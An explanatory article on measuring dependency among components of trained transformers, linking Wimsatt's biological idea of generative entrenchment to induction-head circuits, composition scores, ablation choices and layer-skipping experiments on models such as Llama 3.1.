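# Measuring dependency depth of features and circuits inside trained networks

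## What does it mean for one part of a network to depend on another?

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the function does some task well. Training, rather than a human designer, determines what each part of the network does. Later computations come to use the results of earlier ones, so damage to one part can disrupt many others. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that analyzes trained networks to find out what their parts do. Two of its open questions are how to measure how much of a network depends on a given part, and whether the parts with the most depending on them are also the hardest to change by further training.

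The second question has an older counterpart in biology. An embryo's later structures depend on its earlier ones, so a mutation that disturbs an early structure can disturb everything that follows. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called this property generative entrenchment and argued that entrenched parts of an organism evolve slowly.

### The definition and where it came from

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent a system as a directed graph whose nodes are parts, processes or events. An arrow from one node to another means that the presence or operation of the first has consequences for the second. A node's generative entrenchment is how much depends on it downstream, measured by the number of other nodes that can be reached by following the arrows from it. Only characteristic effects count, meaning effects regular enough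 for natural selection to act on.

Wimsatt and Schank say they leave "magnitude" vague because several measures could stand in for it. The simplest is a count of downstream nodes, which treats every causal interaction as equally important. They tried other measures on simulated gene circuits and got qualitatively similar results. In neural networks, however, different ways of counting can rank the same parts in opposite orders, as a small example below shows.

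The theory predicts that, other things being equal, nodes with more parts downstream of them change less over evolution, mostly because a change to them is more likely to break something. If a change to a node leaves each of the *n* parts downstream of it working with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them still work is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 59% for five parts and about 0.5% for fifty. In the simplest selection models, the chance that a modification is an improvement also falls exponentially with *n*.

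The zoologist Rupert Riedl published an argument similar to Wimsatt's in 1978 under the name "burden", and Wallace Arthur has developed another since 1982. Schank and Wimsatt (1987), in *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution*, date the start of their own project to fourteen years earlier. An early version of the idea used a lock as an example, which Moser and Smaldino (2022) retell and apply to firms in *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment*. The economist Herbert Simon had imagined a combination lock with ten wheels of ten numbers each. Opening it blind means searching ten billion combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right number, a hundred tries are enough. In Wimsatt's "developmental lock", turning any wheel also resets the correct answer for every wheel to its right. The lock is still easy to solve from left to right, but going back to change the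 first wheel means solving the other nine again, while changing the last wheel doesn't affect the others.

In the lock, the earliest wheel always has the most dependents. For organisms, Wimsatt claims only that features that appear earlier are more likely to be needed by later ones and have more dependents on average, so an early feature can still have none.

### What the simulations support

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that selection cannot maintain a large gene-control network against mutation. His model had a population of 100 circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. In each generation, each end of a connection had a 0.005 probability of moving to a random gene. Every connection that departed from an ideal wiring diagram lowered the circuit's fitness by the same amount, 0.05. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the good connections with random ones.

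Wimsatt and Schank thought the model's weak point was that it applied the same penalty to every lost connection. In almost any circuit, some connections lead to no further genes, while others lead to a long chain of them. They reran the model with a penalty that rose with the number of nodes downstream of the lost connection. The total loss hardly changed, with the share of good connections settling at about 50%, but the losses now fell almost entirely on connections with low entrenchment.

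A later, larger version showed the effect more clearly. It had 100 genes and 100 connections, with penalties of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06 spread evenly among the connections, and any circuit whose penalties added up to 1 or more died. Over 2,000 generations, the connections with the two smallest penalties kept declining, while those with the two largest dipped and then recovered almost completely. Those with the middle penalty stayed at around 76–80%. This is partly because a fixed penalty removes a larger share of fitness as a population deteriorates. A loss of 0.05 is 5% of a fitness of 1.0 but 10% of a fitness of 0.5. Modest differences in importance could therefore decide whether a connection survived.

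The simulations are good evidence for half of the theory, that selection keeps parts whose loss does more harm. They provide no evidence for the other half, that losing a part does more harm when more parts depend on it, because the models assumed this. Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge that they used entrenchment in the first model only to set the penalties, and in the later model they assigned the penalties directly. A connection with few dependents would have lasted just as long as one with many if both had the same penalty.

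They also list complications that their models leave out. Duplicate parts and functional redundancy reduce dependence on any single part, and modularity (organisation into semi-independent units) reduces dependence between parts, so all three should lower entrenchment. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have redundancy, since other components sometimes compensate when one fails.

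The other complication is that embryos do not follow the lock model very closely. If earlier stages were always more entrenched, the earliest ones should be the most alike across species. *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* (Zeng and Irie, 2026) reviews comparisons of gene activity across whole embryos. In vertebrates, fruit flies and several other groups, the middle of development is the most conserved, and the stages before and after it vary more, a pattern biologists call the developmental hourglass. Wimsatt and Schank knew of this pattern, and of amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins whose early stages vary more than the theory predicts. They suspected that the principle was sound but the models were too simple.

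One proposed explanation for the hourglass was that disturbances kill more embryos in the middle period. Zeng and Irie describe experiments on zebrafish, clawed frogs and chickens in which the damage was worst earlier, around gastrulation, when the embryo first folds into layers. So the stage most sensitive to disturbance was not the most conserved. The experimenters used only a single, severe level of disturbance and did not measure how well the survivors reproduced. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer resistance to change directly from a measurement of damage.

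### The parts of a transformer

Drawing a dependency graph for a language model requires knowing what could serve as its nodes and arrows. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its structure in a form suited to drawing such a graph. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything previous layers have added.

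Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head takes information from the stream at one token's position and adds it to the stream at another's. The MLP processes each position separately. Its neurons each compute a weighted sum of the stream's values, apply a simple nonlinear function, and add the result back to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

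Whatever one layer adds to the shared stream stays there unless another layer cancels it, so every component has a potential arrow to every component in every later layer. Elhage and colleagues make these connections explicit as "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. In a 50-layer model, every head in the first layer can reach all 49 later layers. Counting downstream nodes on the wiring diagram would therefore only recover the layer number, and two heads in the same layer would always get the same count. We have to draw the arrows by measuring what later parts actually use.

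Choosing the nodes is also difficult, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for this. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations (the numbers passing through the network on a given input). This can work if few properties are present at once. Researchers usually use "feature" to mean a direction of this kind that responds to a recognisable property of the input, though Sharkey and colleagues say that the term still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

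The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its first layer, the encoder, scores the activation vector against a long list of candidate features and sets nearly all the scores to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, has a direction for each candidate and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the few that remain. Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. In a variant called a transcoder, the small network predicts the next layer's activations from the current ones instead of rebuilding its own input.

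The rebuilt vector is never exact, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million candidate features into GPT-4, its language-modelling performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point also changes the features, and often fewer than half stay the same, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, but a count of a feature's dependents still partly reflects the autoencoder used.

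A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes circuit analysis as a search for the smallest such set. Here, a component is anything a researcher can single out and intervene on, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a feature.

The basic intervention is ablation, which replaces one component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Researchers then measure what changes, usually the loss, which is the prediction error that training reduces. Some of the change is direct, because the component's own contribution to the final prediction is gone. The rest is indirect, because later components receive a different input, and only this part shows that something inside the network depends on the component. Path patching can separate the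 two by changing what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections intact.

All of this can also happen at different points during a network's training. Developers first pretrain a language model on a lot of general text, then fine-tune it on smaller, more specific data, such as examples of helpful answers. Copies of the weights saved during training are called checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used seven checkpoints of two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000 of pretraining. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at each checkpoint and matched features between consecutive checkpoints by how closely their activations on the same text correlated.

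### Three claims inside one word

A part of a network can be "entrenched" in any of three senses, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Component B has a run-time dependence on component A if, in the finished network, B works worse when A is removed. Ablating A tests this. B has a developmental dependence on A if B would not have formed, or would have formed later, had A not formed first. Testing this requires interfering with A during training and observing the effect on B. Ablating A after training can't test it, because B already exists. A is resistant to change if, under further training, it keeps its function, form or place more than its age, layer and size would predict. Testing this requires training the network further and comparing A with similar components that have less built on them.

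Developmental dependence can be strong even when run-time dependence later mostly disappears, as with the notochord, a rod of tissue that runs along the back of a vertebrate embryo. Neighbouring tissues need its signals to develop, including the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. In many vertebrates, the backbone later takes over the notochord's supporting role entirely.

Fujimoto, Yamanaka and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring potential effects of the developmental burden associated with the vertebrate notochord*, compared gene activity in chicken and turtle embryos, whose lineages split about 250 million years ago. Across some 12,000 matched genes, activity in the notochord was no more conserved than in the neural tube or in the somites (the blocks of tissue that give rise to vertebrae and muscle), and in some comparisons less. Yet every vertebrate develops a notochord,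 and genes in the signalling pathway it uses to direct neighbouring tissues showed a weak tendency to be better conserved than the rest. How conserved the notochord appears therefore depends on whether one measures its presence, its signalling or its overall gene activity. Studies of networks should likewise specify which property they measure. Stecher and colleagues track what a feature responds to separately from the direction it adds to the stream, because either can change while the other stays the same.

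Each mismatch is easy to imagine in a network. An early circuit might supply a rough signal that lets a better circuit form, and then fall out of use. The better circuit would depend on the early one developmentally but not at run time. Or a head that forms late might provide a cleaner version of some information that an older circuit then starts to use. The older circuit would depend on the head at run time, although it formed without it. A component that nothing depends on can also stay fixed during fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data never activate it and so provide no training signal to change it.

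The theory of generative entrenchment links the three claims with an argument about random mutation and selection. That argument may not apply to trained networks, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights together in whatever direction reduces the loss.

### Depth, breadth and reliance

There are also several ways to measure how much depends on a component. Dependency depth is the number of successive steps of computation built on the component. Dependency breadth is the number of other components or tasks that use it. Reliance is how much removing the component raises loss or lowers accuracy, compared with removing a matched random component.

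A small invented network has three components of interest, A, B and C. A feeds a chain of five components, each using the output of the one before. B feeds four components, each of which feeds straight into the output. C feeds two components, one of which feeds one more. A's chain handles a rare kind of input, the four components that B feeds can all get nearly the same information elsewhere, and the components that C feeds contribute to almost every prediction. The last column gives made-up losses consistent with this description. For comparison, removing a random component of similar size would raise the loss by 0.02.

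| Component | Depth (longest chain built on it) | Breadth (direct users) | All downstream components | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

A is the deepest, B is the broadest, and the network relies most on C. Counting downstream nodes ranks the three in the reverse order of how much the network relies on them.

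Breadth is also ambiguous because the users being counted can be components or tasks. Geneticists have had the same problem when measuring how many functions a gene has. *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes* gives the extreme case of CAPN13, a human protein that is narrow when measured by its single annotated biological process but very broad when measured by its more than 750 recorded interactions with other proteins.

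The quantities will often go together. For example, genes with many interaction partners tend to be essential to survival, which links breadth to reliance. But *Aligning functional network constraint to evolutionary outcomes* cautions that this is not enough to infer how such genes will evolve, and some studies have found connected genes evolving faster than comparable unconnected ones. In Wimsatt and Schank's first model, the downstream count and the harm from losing a part could not vary independently, because one determined the other. In a trained network they can, and a component like A would show the difference. If only the harm from losing a part protects it from change, A should change about as easily as any other rarely used component, however long the chain built on it.

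## How do induction heads depend on previous-token heads?

The best-understood dependency inside a language model is that of induction heads on previous-token heads, both of which are kinds of attention head. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B a more likely next token. To do this, it has to find a position whose preceding token was A. In most transformers, a previous-token head makes this possible by copying information about each token to the position after it.

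Elhage and colleagues discovered this arrangement in 2021 in small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) then studied 34 models and defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the probability of that token. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on phrases it memorised in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of having more context. These models therefore rely heavily on induction heads, which in turn depend on previous-token heads.

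### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, and values determine what information moves.

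Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text that contains the words "visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" as the next word. In its simplest form, the mechanism has four steps:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back, to the first "Aunt". It adds a vector meaning "preceded by Aunt" to the stream at "Sally", in a different direction from the one that represents "Aunt" itself.
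2. The same head does this everywhere, so "Whenever" carries the information that a full stop came before it, "I" that "Whenever" did, and so on.
3. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the "preceded by" vectors, so the best match for "Aunt" is the key at "Sally".
4. The induction head attends to "Sally", copies its identity to the current position and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next.

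The induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. In the small two-layer models in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads were in the second.

The circuit in Haiku is less tidy. Most of the connections from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" linked an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones went through the same few heads. But these heads weren't purely positional, because their attention came mainly from matching first names with the titles that precede names. The later heads likewise combined a match on any name with a more specific match on the names of aunts and uncles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an even looser case from the same model, a head that attends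 from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches on the vowel sound instead of the token, but then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the keys of selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead. Induction on this prompt therefore depends on what the keys at "Sally" contain, which their earlier attribution graphs had not shown. The intervention did not test the first half of the circuit, because it changed the keys and not the heads that supply them. The researchers also had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

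### Composition and the composition score

Elhage and colleagues say that two heads compose when the later head uses the earlier head's output. They distinguish three types of composition by whether that output goes into the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. The circuit above uses K-composition.

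The connection is visible in the weights. Elhage and colleagues combine each head's weights into two matrices. The QK matrix combines the query and key weights and determines the attention score between two positions. The OV matrix combines the value and output weights and turns the vector at the attended position into what the head writes. Let *a* and *s* be the vectors for "Aunt" and "Sally", with head 1 the previous-token head and head 2 the induction head. Ignoring normalisation and everything else in the stream, the vector at "Sally" after head 1 has acted is *s* + OV₁*a*. The induction head's attention score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" is then

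*a*ᵀ QK₂ (*s* + OV₁*a*) = *a*ᵀ QK₂ *s* + *a*ᵀ (QK₂ OV₁) *a*

The second term is the previous-token head's contribution. At a position preceded by token *b*, it is *a*ᵀ (QK₂ OV₁) *b*. Induction works if the product QK₂ OV₁ makes this term large when *a* and *b* are the same token and small when they differ.

The composition score measures how large that product is compared with the two matrices that go into it:

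K-composition score = ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing QK₂ with its transpose gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with OV₂ gives the one for V-composition. The score always lies between 0 and 1, as the blog post *formalizing composition* explains. Random matrices also score above 0, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shapes.

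For example, suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the earlier head wrote only to the first. A later head that read only the first dimension would score 1, one that read only the second would score 0, and one that read both equally would score 1/√2, or about 0.71.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in most detail, the only significant composition seemed to be K-composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads. They later found that a bug had made their code compute a different quantity that happened to respond strongly to induction and filter out other kinds of composition. The corrected scores still showed the link to the previous-token head, but they also showed that two of the induction heads depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

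### What the weights can and cannot establish

A composition score needs no input text, so researchers can compute it for every pair of heads in a model and pick candidates to study further. But the score only describes a possible connection. It doesn't measure how often the model uses that connection or how much worse the later head would work without it.

The score has problems even as a description of the wiring. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later head gives the second dimension ten times the weight of the first. Its connection to the earlier head is as strong as before, but the score falls from 0.71 to 0.10 because the larger weights increase the denominator. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object to this sensitivity to scale in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares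 the directions one head writes to with those the other takes input from, ignoring how heavily each head weights them. In a two-layer model with two previous-token heads, the composition score clearly linked only one of them to the top induction head, while the projection kernel linked both.

The two measures disagree most about the strongest connections, which are the ones a dependency graph would include. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.84–0.89, depending on the type of composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it was between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel's strongest links included more of the heads that earlier experiments had found to work together, which is some reason to prefer it.

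A low score doesn't rule out dependence either. *Formalizing composition* notes that an MLP can move information from one direction of the residual stream to another. A later head could then depend on an earlier one through an MLP even if the two heads' weights barely overlap.

Intervening on the connection itself gives better evidence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which one of two names appears twice. The patches changed what individual heads passed to the induction heads' keys at the token after the name's first appearance. The heads for which this had an effect attended mainly to the previous token. Patching the inputs to the queries had no significant effect, so in this model and on this task the dependency runs through the keys. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair, in which head 11 in layer 4 feeds head 5 in layer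 5. The projection kernel also gives that previous-token head high scores with induction heads, so for this head the weights and the intervention are consistent.

Induction heads depend more on information about the previous token than on the particular head that supplies it. Olsson and colleagues altered a transformer so that each key was a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. With the altered keys, one-layer models showed the improvement in using context that otherwise appears only in models with two or more layers.

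Induction heads can also depend more strongly on earlier heads than they do in the standard circuit. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of predicting only the next token. A blank contains no token from which to build a query, so the induction heads in these models use first-layer heads that attend to a neighbouring token for both the query and the key.

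### Removing the previous-token heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed whole groups of heads from three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE 1B-7B has seven billion but uses only about one billion for each token. Xu tested the models on 2,000 synthetic sequences in which a random pair of tokens, A B, appeared once and A appeared again at the end. A model was correct if its top prediction was B.

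Xu chose the heads by where they attended on these sequences. An induction head had to give the position after the earlier A at least 50 times the attention it would get from an even spread. A previous-token head had to give the preceding position at least 100 times the even share, and this had to be the head's strongest pattern. The random heads in the last column are controls, which should come from the same layers as the tested heads, in equal numbers.

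| Model | Accuracy before removal | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 0.00% (8 heads) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 0.00% (9 heads) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 0.30% (8 heads) | 1.30% |

Removing the previous-token heads abolished induction about as completely as removing the induction heads themselves, as expected if the induction heads depend on them. But the models were already bad at the task. OLMo 1B gave only 20 correct answers out of 2,000 (1.00%), and removing random heads raised that to 44. In OLMoE, removing random heads cut the number of correct answers from 96 to 26, while removing the previous-token heads cut it to 6, so random removal caused most of the same drop.

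The control is also doubtful. Xu's tables show identical figures for random heads in both experiments, although the previous-token groups are two to three times as large as the induction groups and include heads from other layers. Xu seems to have reused the control from the induction experiment. If so, the previous-token result has no matched control.

The effects of random removals also vary a lot between draws. Xu repeated the control for a larger set of 11 heads in Pythia 1B with eight new random draws, and accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In the original draw it was 36.05%, about nine times the intact model's accuracy, and Xu could not find out why.

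The choice of heads also makes the results harder to interpret. In OLMo and OLMoE, the previous-token and induction groups partly overlap, so the experiment removed some induction heads directly. Some of the previous-token heads are also poorly placed to affect induction. Two induction heads, in layers 2 and 4, account for nearly all of OLMo's induction, but its most selective previous-token head is in layer 11, too late to feed either of them. Pythia 1B is the cleanest case because its two groups don't overlap. Even there, the experiment measured only induction, so it can't distinguish the loss of one input to the keys from more general damage. One head that Luger and colleagues examined did three unrelated things across ordinary text, so removing eight heads may disrupt more than induction. The three results fit the mechanism that path patching had already supported, but add little independent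 evidence for it.

Xu's experiment on a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters started from a more useful accuracy of 16.1%. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5–10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. These three previous-token heads may not have been the ones that supplied the keys, or other heads may have compensated for each removal. The second explanation is plausible because Singh and colleagues found that the wiring can be many-to-many, with several previous-token heads feeding each induction head. Removing all the previous-token heads together would help distinguish these explanations.

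In another of Xu's models, with 51 million parameters, removing heads individually did greatly understate their joint importance. The model relied mostly on four heads for a task that required retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, or 37 in total, but removing all four at once lowered it by 69.

A follow-up by Xu, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), acknowledges that a single random control can vary by several points when baselines are 4–5%, so it uses four to eight draws. With these controls, it found that a third kind of head also matters in OLMoE. Removing one duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, lowered induction accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads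 in GPT-2 small by how strongly they compose with induction heads. Duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 2, compared with 4 for previous-token heads. The two-head circuit is the minimal version, and a count of what real induction heads depend on should include more than previous-token heads.

### The corpus-switch test

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also tests whether induction heads survive a change of training data. The same 124-million-parameter model was trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and then for 8,000 steps on another collection, OpenWebText. The same five heads, and no others, met the threshold for induction at the end of each phase, and their selectivity stayed roughly constant throughout the second phase.

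Xu acknowledges that the test was mild. Both collections are English web text, the second phase was short, and the model was already well trained when the data changed.

A harsher test of the same kind would still reveal little about generative entrenchment, because it tracks the induction heads rather than the previous-token heads they depend on in this circuit. Generative entrenchment predicts that previous-token heads change less than similar heads with fewer dependents. Induction heads may have dependents of their own, but Xu did not measure how many or compare the five heads with others that have fewer. There was also little change to compare, since the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text, as inactive heads often do, was 20.1% both before and after the switch.

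The stability of the induction heads also does not show that the previous-token heads were stable. The five induction heads had to keep receiving information about preceding tokens to stay selective, but the model had at least nine previous-token heads, and a different combination of them could have supplied that information by the end.

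## How far do the effects of removing one layer spread?

The experiments on induction heads each tested a dependency that researchers already suspected. An ablation cascade is a more general method, in which a researcher removes one component, lets the change spread through the rest of the network, and records how much the output of every later component changes. Repeating this for each component produces a matrix with a row for every component removed and a column for every later one affected. Most studies use whole layers, which keeps the matrix manageable. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, which form 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Its attention heads form about 13 million such pairs.

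### What to put in a removed component's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no setting for "absent". Later components always receive some vector, so an ablation has to supply one. The three usual choices of vector are based on different assumptions about absence.

Zero ablation removes a component's whole contribution to the residual stream. Part of that contribution may be nearly the same on every input, and later layers will have adapted to it during training. Mean ablation keeps this constant part and, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, removes only the deviation from it on a particular input. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, which gives later layers a realistic vector that contains information about the wrong text.

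How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical pattern tested. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero.

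The effect of the replacement method also depends on how much of the network the researcher replaces. *Through the Looking Glass* scored how necessary a selected set of components was for a prediction, and got 81% when replacing them with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampling. When the experiment kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but only 5% with means and 3% with resampling.

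Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. The replacement deletes information that later components need, and it can "spoof" them by supplying false or contradictory information. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant replacement that raises the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the two-name sentences used in the path-patching experiments. For the median component, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as a resampled output and 11% as much as zero. Most of the damage from the standard methods therefore came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

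Results from zero ablation can still be right. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe zero as an arbitrary value, but their conclusions held when they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation.

When the unit removed is smaller than a layer, the result also depends on where the zeros are written. An attention block mixes its heads' outputs in a final projection, so zeros written after that step don't remove a single head. Removing whole layers avoids this problem. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this misplaced zeroing with a correct ablation in GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

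### Skipping a layer

The standard layer-skipping procedure comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

1. Run a prompt through the model and save hₗ, the residual stream entering each layer *l*.
2. Run the prompt again but skip layer *s*, passing the stream that enters it straight to the next layer. Save the new streams, h′ₗ.
3. For each later layer, subtract the stream entering it from the stream leaving it. This gives the layer's contribution in each run.
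4. Divide the size of the difference between the two contributions by the size of the original one: ‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h′ₗ₊₁ − h′ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖.
5. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts.

A value of 0 means the later layer added the same vector as before. A value of 1 means the change was as large as the original contribution, which happens, for example, if the later layer stops adding anything. Higher values are possible, but Csordás and colleagues cap their plots at 1. Skipping a layer zero-ablates everything it would have added, so some of the measured change may be spoofing.

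A second version isolates the effects on future tokens. It skips layer *s* up to a randomly chosen position in the text and measures changes only after that position, so it records only effects that attention carries from earlier positions to later ones.

In both versions the change propagates. If skipping layer 10 alters layer 11, then layer 12 receives both changes, and so on up the network. A high value for layers 10 and 40 therefore doesn't establish that layer 40 uses anything layer 10 wrote. To find direct connections, Csordás and colleagues use a local variant. They subtract layer *s*'s contribution from the input to one later layer, leave the layers in between as they were, and measure how much that later layer's contribution changes. (Their printed formula subtracts hₛ, the entire stream entering layer *s*, but their text describes removing only the contribution, which is what the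 comparison needs.)

An invented three-layer example shows the difference. Suppose the token supplies the number 4, and each layer writes one number to its own place in the stream. Layer 1 writes 4. Layer 2 adds layer 1's number to the token's and writes 8, so skipping layer 1 halves layer 2's output. The table gives the relative change in output for three possible versions of layer 3.

| What layer 3 writes | Skip layer 1 and let the change propagate | Remove layer 1 from layer 3's input only | Skip layer 2 |
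|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2's number (8) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1's number plus the token's (8) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 2's number minus layer 1's (4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first version of layer 3 depends on layer 1 only through layer 2, and the second depends on layer 1 directly. Skipping layer 1 changes both by the same amount, but local removal changes only the second. In the third version, skipping layer 1 lowers both numbers in the subtraction by 4, so the answer stays the same even though layer 3 uses layer 1 directly. A zero in the propagated matrix therefore doesn't prove independence. The last column needs only one set of values because the two methods are identical for neighbouring layers.

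### Late layers change the output but not each other

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much. Second-half layers, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on future tokens.

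They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token and computes little that the model reuses later. Other measurements changed at about the same depth. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. From around the middle of the network, its predictions moved quickly towards the final ones. The layers' contributions also became smaller relative to the stream and began to strengthen what it already contained instead of partly erasing it.

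Late layers are an interesting case for the theory of generative entrenchment because they have few dependents, but the output relies heavily on them.

The local matrix is sparser, with a few scattered pairs of strongly connected layers that are often far apart. When Csordás and colleagues restricted it to future tokens, the remaining pairs suggested mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, as induction heads do.

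The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did a 70B version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the contrast between the halves was weaker at 8B and 14B. In the 32B model, early layers hardly affected one another across positions. Information from earlier tokens began to matter at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer seemed to collect most of it. So layers don't always build on each other most in the first half of a model.

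Csordás and colleagues took maxima because a late layer might matter only on the rare occasions when a problem needs it. This strengthens their evidence about late layers, since a low maximum means that no token in the sample showed a large effect. Their evidence about early layers is weaker because one unusual token is enough to produce a high maximum, which may therefore reflect something that seldom happens. But the sample was only ten maths problems, and a layer that mattered only for translation, say, could show only small effects on all of them.

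### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the last, then longer problems should need more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues reduced each matrix to a single number, the depth score. They first calculated each layer's importance, *e*ₗ, as its average effect on all later layers at future tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

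depth score = Σ *l* *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ

In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. Reversing the importances raises it to 3.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts, or hops. They used 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops in either Llama or Qwen models. The researchers infer that the models don't solve harder problems by using deeper layers to build on earlier results.

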